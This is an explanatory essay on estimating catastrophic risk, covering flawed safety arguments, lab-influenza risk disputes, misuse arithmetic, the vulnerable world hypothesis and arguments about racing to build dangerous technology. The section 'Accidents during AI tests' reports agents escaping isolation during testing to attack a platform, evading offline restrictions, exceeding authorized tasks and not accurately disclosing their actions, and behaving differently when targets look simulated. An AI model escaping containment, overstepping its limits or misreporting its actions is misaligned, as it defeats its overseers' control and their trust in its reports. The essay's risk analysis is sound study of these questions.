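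The overall risk of an accident is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose that a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is sound and disaster happens anyway is just under one in a billion, while the chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is one in a million. The total risk is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck.

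This can easily reverse a decision. With the world population of 6.5 billion that Ord and colleagues used, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone amounts to 6.5 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 6,500. A project that would save 1,000 lives is therefore worth a one-in-a-billion risk but not a one-in-a-million risk, even without counting future generations.

The correction matters much less when the stated risk is already substantial. It might raise a 10% risk to 10.001%, which would hardly ever change a decision. It also reliably raises the estimate only when the stated risk is tiny. A flawed argument can overstate a risk as well as understate it, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion.

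A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cited a study of biomedical papers that estimated journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many papers with serious mistakes are never retracted, so the rate of flaws must be higher. Even hospital staff, who know a mistake could kill someone, get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

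The background theory can be wrong as well as the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing that radioactive decay heats it. Even when the theory is right, the model built on it can leave something out. In 1954, weapon designers at Los Alamos predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons. They had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, and the actual yield was 15 megatons. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Scientists at the same laboratory had made the safety argument for Trinity without an experimental measurement of the reaction that worried them.

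Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

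The argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that planets and stars have survived similar natural collisions. When RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival proves less than it seems to. After correcting for this bias, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than before.

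The hardest part of the formula is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. In the example it was 1 in 1,000. If it were one in a million, the total risk would be only two in a billion, and the correction would hardly matter. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a risk below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level the first part of the formula is negligible, and the total depends almost entirely on the second. Ord and colleagues calculated that, if people would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without an argument for it. But nobody had an argument for a higher figure either, and the formula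 doesn't provide one.

More evidence can shrink the problem. If two safety arguments are independent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Mangano and Steven Giddings took a similar approach to the fear that the LHC would make black holes. They first argued that tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they could be dangerous only if they shed their electric charge, which known physics suggests they couldn't do. If they could, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or such black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A single mistake is unlikely to undermine all three arguments.

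Some people object that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a version of the objection known as "Pascal's mugging", in which anyone can block any action by claiming it has a tiny chance of causing a large enough disaster. Ord and colleagues answered that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. Teller's nitrogen reaction was different because it was a specific way for a bomb to cause a disaster that would not otherwise happen.

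### Two estimates for laboratory influenza

The risk of igniting the atmosphere had to be estimated without any past cases, but laboratories that handle dangerous microbes do have accident records. Even so, in a dispute over altered influenza viruses, experts' risk estimates differed by a factor of millions.

Scientists produced variants of avian influenza that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as substitutes for humans. After an intense public debate, 39 researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for a broader class of experiments. It lifted this funding pause in December 2017, after adopting an oversight framework, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

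During the second pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) roughly estimated the danger in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. American high-containment laboratories had recorded four accidental infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. In simple models, the chance that such an infection would spread widely was 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this research.

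*Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* corrected the death tolls in Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) to between 20 million and 1.6 billion. The expected toll is therefore 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. Even 2,000 deaths would be a very great harm to accept for a year's research. Lipsitch and Inglesby also argued that the only benefits to weigh against these deaths are those that safer research could not provide for the same money.

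The virologist Ron Fouchier, who worked on these viruses at Erasmus MC in the Netherlands, came to the opposite conclusion. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he estimated that a worker in his laboratory would catch a virus and pass it on less than once every 33 billion years. At that rate, even a virus that would kill 1.6 billion people would cause an average of less than a tenth of a death per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the chance of a pandemic, 0.01% per laboratory-year, is more than three million times as high as his.

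Fouchier noted that none of the infections in the American records involved a virus, so he put the starting rate below 1 per 70,000 worker-years. He divided this by 10 for his laboratory's airtight cabinets, training and other precautions, by about 3 for vaccination and by 5 for antiviral drugs. He then divided the chance that an infected worker would infect anyone else by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker should release less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the viruses had adapted to ferrets rather than people. Together, these reductions made his estimate of the risk almost three million times smaller.

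In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the factor of 10 for precautions arbitrary and objected that no data supported the factor of 100 for quarantine. They thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They also suspected double counting, because many workers in the accident records had already received vaccines and prompt treatment.

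The absence of viral infections in the records is weaker evidence than Fouchier suggested. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a standard rule that if something has not happened in a given number of laboratory-years, its true rate could plausibly be as high as three divided by that number. For 2,044 laboratory-years, the limit is about 0.15% per year, not much below the 0.2% they started with.

Their strongest objection is that one human error can defeat all the safeguards at once. Fouchier multiplied the effects of his safeguards together, as if each would still work when the others failed. But in three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff moved dangerous material out of containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless. Someone infected in the laboratory that received such material might have no airtight cabinet, vaccine or quarantine, and might not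 know she had been exposed.

Suppose that Fouchier's argument is 99% likely to be sound, and that if it isn't, the true risk is only the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The formula for flawed arguments then gives a pandemic risk of about one in a million per laboratory-year, roughly 33,000 times Fouchier's figure. With the corrected death tolls, that is 20 to 1,600 expected deaths per laboratory-year. That risk might be acceptable if the research is valuable enough, but it is far too large to ignore.

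Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures are also uncertain. As they acknowledged, the altered viruses might not spread or kill as easily in people, and the most careful laboratories are probably safer than average, but laboratories in some other countries might be less safe. Anyone who lowers the estimated risk because the viruses might be less dangerous in people should also lower the expected benefit. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (2015) found that results in ferrets explain 66% of the variation in how influenza subtypes spread between people, but cannot classify a virus definitively. If ferrets are a poor guide to humans, the altered viruses are less dangerous, but the experiments also reveal less about which natural viruses to fear.

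For mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, there isn't even an accident record to argue about.

### Accidents during AI tests

AI developers test their systems partly to find out how dangerous they are, and in 2026 some systems escaped during testing or training. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in an August investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported that month.

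A similar incident happened on a smaller scale on 20 September. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an agent that OpenAI had designed to work offline got around its restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run. The company then suspended training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with external tools, until it had better safeguards.

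Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model had gone beyond its authorized tasks in internal tests and had not always accurately disclosed its actions. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* described the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for slower development that month.

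A claim that an agent cannot get out of its test environment is a safety argument, and like the argument about nitrogen it may be flawed. Unlike a nitrogen nucleus, an agent trained to find security flaws may look for one in its own containment and find it. In early September, OpenAI had announced that the earlier GPT-6 Astra could, with suitable tools, discover unknown flaws and attack secure systems without human help. As models get better at hacking, developers have more need to test them but can rely less on ordinary computer security during the tests.

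One solution is to test the model against simulated targets. The UK's AI Security Institute did this with GPT-6 Astra, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reported that the model completed an unauthorized attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks harmed no one because the targets were simulated. But simulation can also make a test less informative, since a model may behave differently if it recognizes that the targets aren't real. The institute said this could have influenced some of the results.

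Cancelling a release protects the public from a model's mistakes, but it does not remove this kind of risk, since both escapes happened inside the company before any release. A policy that applies only from release therefore starts too late. For a sufficiently dangerous system, the decision to train it or run the first test may matter more than the decision to release it, as the decision to test did at Trinity.

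Conclusions about extinction are much harder to draw. The incidents are good evidence that containment can fail, which is the last term of Ord and colleagues' formula, but weak evidence about the chance of catastrophe when it does. To kill everyone, an agent that can break into a website would also need the means to do so and some reason to try, and people would have to fail to stop it. In September, OpenAI stopped the training run within hours.

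A few escapes without a catastrophe do not show that escapes are safe. As with the laboratory infections, so few cases are compatible with a fairly high rate of catastrophe, and future agents may be much more capable than the ones that have escaped so far.

The argument about AI doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. These estimates rest largely on expert judgement rather than accident statistics, but the paper argues that decision-makers often have nothing better and still have to choose. When someone puts the risk at 10%, doubts about the argument could lower the figure as easily as raise it.

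In Jones's model, with γ set to 2, AI that speeds up growth but doesn't lengthen lives is worth an extinction risk of at most 4.9%. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% should therefore go ahead, while someone who thinks it is 10% should not. The events of 2026 give both of them reason to expect more accidents, but cannot show which estimate is more accurate.

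## The risk of misuse

Longer tests and better containment can make accidents less likely, but they do little to prevent misuse. Once other people can copy a technology, the harm depends on how everyone who obtains it uses it. The risk of misuse can therefore be reason enough not to develop a technology, even when the risk of an accident is acceptably low.

### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that 1,000 people or groups could use a technology to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any given year. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one of them does it within a year is

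1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Over ten years, the chance rises to 63%. If a million people have the same ability, the chance that all of them hold back for even one year is practically zero.

With these numbers, the possibility of misuse reverses the decision about the hypothetical technology, which is worth +10 if it works and −500 if it causes a catastrophe. If its developer reduces the risk of an accident to 0.1%, its expected value is about +9.5 without misuse. If 1,000 others can misuse it, the expected value falls to about −39, even counting only the first year, and eliminating the remaining accident risk would not make it positive. Fewer than 200 others would be enough to make the expected value negative.

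The calculation assumes that everyone is equally dangerous, which is false. If one of the 1,000 had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other 999 had none, the total risk would be 10%, almost the same as before. But stopping that one person would remove all of the risk, whereas excluding one of 1,000 equally dangerous people would barely reduce it. Unequal danger also changes how the risk builds up over time. If 1 in 10,000 people would cause a catastrophe at the first opportunity and nobody else ever would, a group of 1,000 would still have a 9.5% chance of including such a person. But a group that got through its first year safely would stay safe until someone new joined.

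People's choices aren't independent, either. A war could give many people a motive at the same time, and one attack could inspire others. An estimate of the risk can also be wrong for everyone at once. Suppose the annual risk per person is equally likely to be 1 in 5,000 or one in a billion. The average is still about 1 in 10,000, but the annual chance of a catastrophe with a million capable people is now about 50%, because they would almost certainly cause one in the first case and almost certainly not in the second. That is far from certain, but still much too high a risk for the invented technology.

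### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

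Bostrom's main example starts from the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and they would eventually have discovered the secret anyway. Governments could have tried to confiscate all the glass or batteries, but probably not before several cities had been destroyed. Among billions of people, hundreds would each have had their own reason to destroy a city, so the destruction would not have required an organized campaign.

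Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

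He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global economic output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Civilization might recover from either, so the hypothesis could be true even if misuse never caused an existential catastrophe. Someone with the impersonal view would need a further argument before treating devastation and existential catastrophe as similar.

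A technology can be a black ball even if it is harder to use than the glass-and-battery bomb. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear weapon, but if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. He calls both the pathogen and the easy bomb Type-1 vulnerabilities because they put mass destruction within reach of too many people.

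The other types of vulnerability do not depend on people with unusual motives. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause devastation. Two nuclear powers would have such incentives if whichever struck first could destroy the other's weapons and escape retaliation. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people have incentives to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating. Bostrom's example is a version of global warming in which the same emissions raise temperatures by 15 or 20°C. Type-0 covers accidents that even well-coordinated and reasonably careful people would not foresee.

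More caution could prevent a Type-0 disaster, but Bostrom writes that one actor's caution would do "basically nothing" about a Type-1 disaster.

### Remedies that create new dangers

Bostrom considers several ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Stopping all technological development would be close to impossible, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he favours developing protective technologies sooner and avoiding especially dangerous lines of research, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium.

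Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would help less than one might expect. In the example with 1,000 capable people, halving the number of dangerous ones would lower the annual risk from 9.5% to about 4.9%. With a million capable people, a catastrophe would remain practically certain. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers a future technology would require, and the number could vary by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom therefore guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%.

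That leaves much stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers decide whether to intervene. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of world economic output. Every country would have to take part, since a sufficiently deadly pathogen released in any country could kill billions.

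Bostrom acknowledges that mass surveillance could protect despotic regimes from rebellion and let an intolerant majority suppress everyone else. A harmful ideology could also take hold in a world government, with no other country left to show that life could be better. Oppressive surveillance might even radicalize some of the people it is meant to stop.

A permanent worldwide tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that surveillance reduces the chance of an existential catastrophe through misuse from 10% to 1% but creates a 5% chance of permanent tyranny. The total risk falls from 10% to about 6%, so the surveillance is worthwhile. If the risk from misuse is only 4% and surveillance cuts it to 0.4%, the same 5% chance of tyranny raises the total to more than 5%. The case for surveillance is weaker still if people could recover from a disaster caused by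 misuse but not from tyranny.

Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears, because building such a system would take years, while a dangerous discovery might leave people only days or hours to respond. He points out that decades of obvious danger during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but a future government could then switch it on. He suggests designs that would need permission from several independent bodies, but doesn't claim that they would work in practice.

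Bostrom declines to say whether surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall. His argument adds a reason in their favour, whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Narrower measures are a more sensible start, as he also suggests. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that fewer people need their own machines. This would protect against only some dangers, but it would be much less useful to a future dictator.

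### When defenders have the technology too

Most people who obtain a technology would rather protect themselves than attack others, so estimating the risk of misuse from the number of potential attackers alone leaves out defence. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in several kinds of conflict, greater investment by both attackers and defenders should favour attackers at first and defenders later.

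One of their models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that the defenders don't know about. Suppose a system contains N flaws. The attacker has enough skill and time to find A of them, and the defender can find D and fix them. If each side finds flaws at random, the expected number that only the attacker knows about is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the fraction the defender has missed. The results below are for a system with ten flaws and an equally capable attacker and defender.

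| Flaws each side can find | Expected flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws mainly help the attacker while both sides find only a few, because they are unlikely to find the same ones. This changes once both can find nearly all the flaws, since the defender then leaves few gaps.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. An attacker can concentrate troops where the defensive line is thin, but a large enough army can defend the whole border. The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every point of attack and to win, or at least hold, wherever it has full coverage. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. If 100 interceptors are each aimed at one of 100 missiles and have a 90% chance of stopping it, ten missiles get through on average. Interceptors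 would also get in each other's way long before there were enough of them to form a solid wall.

In some respects, the software model makes defence look easier than it is. It assumes that programmers add no new flaws and that a flaw stops being dangerous once a defender finds it. In practice, users may take months to install a fix. On the other hand, if both sides use similar automated tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

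Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work. It is doubtful that the pattern of defenders gaining the advantage at high levels of investment applies to these attacks, because a defender would have to protect nearly everyone, perhaps before anyone knew which pathogen to expect. Even if defenders did eventually win, a catastrophe could happen earlier, while attackers had the advantage.

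### Is faster science worth the risk?

A funder can rarely choose a single invention, because research that leads to new vaccines may also lead to new weapons. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) tried to work out whether faster science does more good than harm. He assumes that science will eventually let small groups engineer deadly viruses, beginning a "time of perils" in which everyone faces an extra annual risk of death, *d*. Pausing science for a year would delay this period by a year, but people would also lose a year of scientific benefits.

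In his simplest version, a parent cares equally about a child and a grandchild. One more year of science exposes the family to an additional year of danger, which could cost both the child's life and the life of the grandchild who would have followed. The expected cost is therefore 2*d* lifetimes. Only the grandchild receives the benefits, because discoveries take decades to spread around the world. Clancy estimates that higher income improves her lifetime well-being by 0.125% and longer life improves it by 0.261%. Science breaks even if

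2*d* = 0.125% + 0.261%, which means *d* ≈ 0.19% a year.

His more detailed models give about 0.12% to 0.15%.

To estimate the danger, Clancy used a tournament in which 170 people debated and forecast catastrophic risks. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were experts in relevant subjects. From their answers, he calculated a *d* of about 0.002% for the superforecasters and 0.04% for the experts, both well below the break-even level. In his preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

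The risk of extinction can reverse this result. The experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk of about 0.023% during the time of perils, more than 140 times the superforecasters' 0.00016%. Clancy measures the value of humanity's long-term future in years of the world's present well-being. Faster science is a mistake if that future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 such years on the experts' forecasts, or more than about 20,000 to 90,000 on the superforecasters'. Someone who expects civilization to last a few thousand years at its present size would therefore reject faster science if she trusts the experts and favor it if she trusts the superforecasters. Anyone who accepts the astronomical numbers behind Bostrom's argument for safety would reject it on either set of forecasts.

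Clancy gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being closer to the truth. In the tournament, people who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Those most worried about AI also assigned much higher probabilities to unrelated natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests general pessimism. In an earlier study, experts' estimates implied between one and five biological attacks from 2013 to 2022, and apparently only one occurred. These are reasonable grounds to lean towards the superforecasters. However, a count of small attacks is very weak evidence about extinction, and the tournament included only 14 biosecurity experts.

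Even if the experts are right, Clancy sees a 50% chance that slowing science would come too late, because researchers have already published what attackers need and AI will eventually help them use it. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would shorten the time of perils by producing defences sooner. Multiplying 25% by 50% twice gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

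Even a 6% chance of being wrong can decide the matter if the mistake is bad enough. Six per cent of the experts' estimate of extinction risk is about 0.0014% a year, roughly nine times the superforecasters' estimate. Ignoring the possible gains from faster defences, a risk that high would make faster science a mistake for anyone who values the long-term future at more than about 2,000 years of present well-being. Clancy acknowledges that the rare bad cases could dominate, but he distrusts calculations so far from historical experience. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with exceptions for unusually dangerous fields. The average return to science is not much help to a funder deciding about one of those fields.

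### What AI adds for a novice

Clancy's concern that it may be too late to slow science depends on whether AI can help people use knowledge that is already public. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use ordinary internet sources, but only one could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

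For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

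With only nine successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. But they had trouble getting accurate answers for one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

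If AI increased the number of capable actors from 1,000 by the same proportion, the annual risk would rise from 9.5% to about 13%, with a range of 7% to 23%. This is only an illustration, since succeeding at one task in a well-stocked laboratory is very different from being able to cause a catastrophe. Still, a modest improvement in novices' success could matter a great deal if many of them were trying.

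The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about later models, or about people with laboratory training, who might know which questions to ask.

### Limiting access

A developer who finds that a model could help attackers can restrict it to approved users. This reduces the number of people who could misuse it, and vetting may also reduce the danger from each of them. If 100 approved users each have a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 1% a year. With a million unvetted users at the same individual risk, a catastrophe is nearly certain. Bostrom similarly argues for screening laboratory staff during the first few years of a dangerous biotechnology, while only specialists can use it.

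Restricted access can also give defenders a head start. For example, GPT-6 Astra's reported ability to find unknown software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. In the model of a system with ten flaws, suppose defenders with the new tool can find eight and attackers without it can find two. The expected number of flaws that only the attackers know about is 0.4. If everyone has the tool, that number is 1.6, the same as if nobody had it.

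The advantage lasts only until attackers get something equally good. They could steal the restricted model or wait for an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Clancy thinks it unlikely that anyone can prevent access to open models without strong safeguards. The delay before an open model has the same dangerous ability as a restricted one is therefore a useful measure of how long restriction can work. General test scores may be misleading about this delay, because an open model could lag in mathematics and still be good enough to help an attacker. A year might be long enough to repair much of the world's important software, but probably not to protect everyone from an engineered virus.

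## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

Many people think that refusing to develop a dangerous technology is futile for the same reason that restricting access to it eventually stops working: others will develop it anyway, and may take less care. In Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder, this thought turned a decision against funding into a decision for it. The argument needs four premises:

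1. Someone will develop the technology whatever we do.
2. If we develop it too, we change who leads.
3. We would make it safer than the others would, or use it better.
4. Our entry does not make the others faster or less careful.

The fourth premise is that competitors will behave the same way whether or not we enter. It can be false even when the other premises are true, but suppose for now that it is true.

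### How sure we have to be

Suppose others are certain to build the technology, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if they lead. Suppose also that if we entered, we would lead and the risk would fall to 5%. Entering then halves the risk. But if there is only a 40% chance that anyone else will build the technology if we stay out, staying out carries a 4% risk, while entering still carries 5%. Staying out is now safer, even though our estimates of how dangerous the technology is and how careful we are haven't changed.

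Entering reduces the risk only if

chance that others build it > our risk ÷ their risk.

In the example, we have to be more than 50% sure that others will build it. If we were only slightly more careful than they are, and could cut the risk to 9%, we would have to be more than 90% sure.

We might also enter and fail to take the lead. Suppose there is an 80% chance that others are building the technology, and that we would beat them only one time in five. If they aren't building it, we lead by default. The risk from entering is then

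0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 10%) = 8.2%,

compared with 8% from staying out. Others will probably build it, we might well lead, and we would be twice as safe, yet entering still makes things slightly worse.

These figures count only catastrophe. Suppose the technology is also worth +10 if it works, and a catastrophe is worth −500, as in the earlier invented example. If there is a 40% chance that others will build it, staying out is worth 0.4 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 500) = −16.4. Entering, if we are sure to lead, is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15.5. Entering is now slightly better because it makes the benefits more likely. But both options are much worse than nobody building the technology, which is worth zero. Anyone who believes these numbers should first find out whether the others can be persuaded to stop.

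### Eventually and soon

People often support the first premise with the technological completion conjecture. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, applied it to important basic capabilities, not to particular technologies. If the conjecture is true, neglecting one line of research would only postpone a capability, as long as scientific and technological development continues. People might reach the capability by another route, or general progress might make the neglected route require very little effort.

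He mentioned two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though science continued. Someone who hopes that humanity will permanently give up a technology is hoping for the second.

Even if the conjecture is true, it gives little support to building anything now, because it leaves open when a technology will be developed. Bostrom acknowledged that funding decisions can bring some capabilities sooner than others, and that people may obtain a capability without using it. Suppose others would certainly build the technology, but 20 years later than we would, and that safety research would by then have reduced their risk from 10% to 4%. Ignoring any dangers that build up in the meantime, it would be better for us not to build it, even though others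 certainly will.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks that people who worry about AI tend to skip this step. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) suspects them of treating any delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. She points out that even one year would give the world eight billion person-years, and only a tiny fraction of that time would have to go into something useful.

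Grace also quotes a passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which a policymaker wants to cut funding for a risky field and researchers protest that someone else will do the work anyway. Bostrom remarks in the book that researchers almost never make this argument when someone proposes to increase their funding, though it would apply just as well.

### Technologies that people have held back

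Grace argues that people hold back valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Most countries have held back from genetically modifying humans, and they did not need a treaty to do so. A valuable technology can go undeveloped for years even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

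AI Impacts has tried to study such cases more carefully in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The group has investigated three, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of how much people gave up by holding back.

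| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries, global organizations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 |

According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, social norms, often backed by regulation, were a major reason that valuable technologies weren't pursued. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering research, which made experiments hard to fund, and small advocacy groups stopped some of the remaining ones. Ethics boards are blamed if they approve a trial that goes badly but get little credit for one that goes well, so they have good reason to refuse. In the United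 States, safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies then built fewer plants and had less chance to learn how to build them cheaply, which helped sustain the restraint.

AI Impacts' main doubt about its cases is whether anyone was really tempted. Earlier COVID vaccines would have saved many lives, but Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more from them, and it is easy to forgo a benefit that would have gone to other people. Geoengineering is a better example of temptation. The group's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to a large country at tens of billions or more. But the group has investigated only three cases. The others on its list, which include fracking, airships and the genetic engineering of humans, are plausible but uninvestigated.

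Most of these cases are also delays. American regulators eventually allowed the strep A trials, and researchers ran a COVID trial with deliberate infection after several vaccines had approval. When the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. Grace's evidence is therefore compatible with Bostrom's conjecture. The cases are good evidence against the claim that someone will build a technology soon whatever we do, but they give little reason to doubt that someone will build it eventually.

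They may not tell us much about AI even in the short run. AI Impacts expects norms to constrain AI too, but less reliably. Scientists have the most influence over a technology while it is young. The researchers closest to mirror bacteria, for example, turned against making them before anyone could. But thousands of people have already built careers in AI. An inspector can recognize a nuclear plant under construction, but may not be able to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or updating a search engine. Developers can probably also keep more of AI's value for themselves. And if a single AI system could threaten everyone, restraint that works as well as it did for nuclear power would not be enough.

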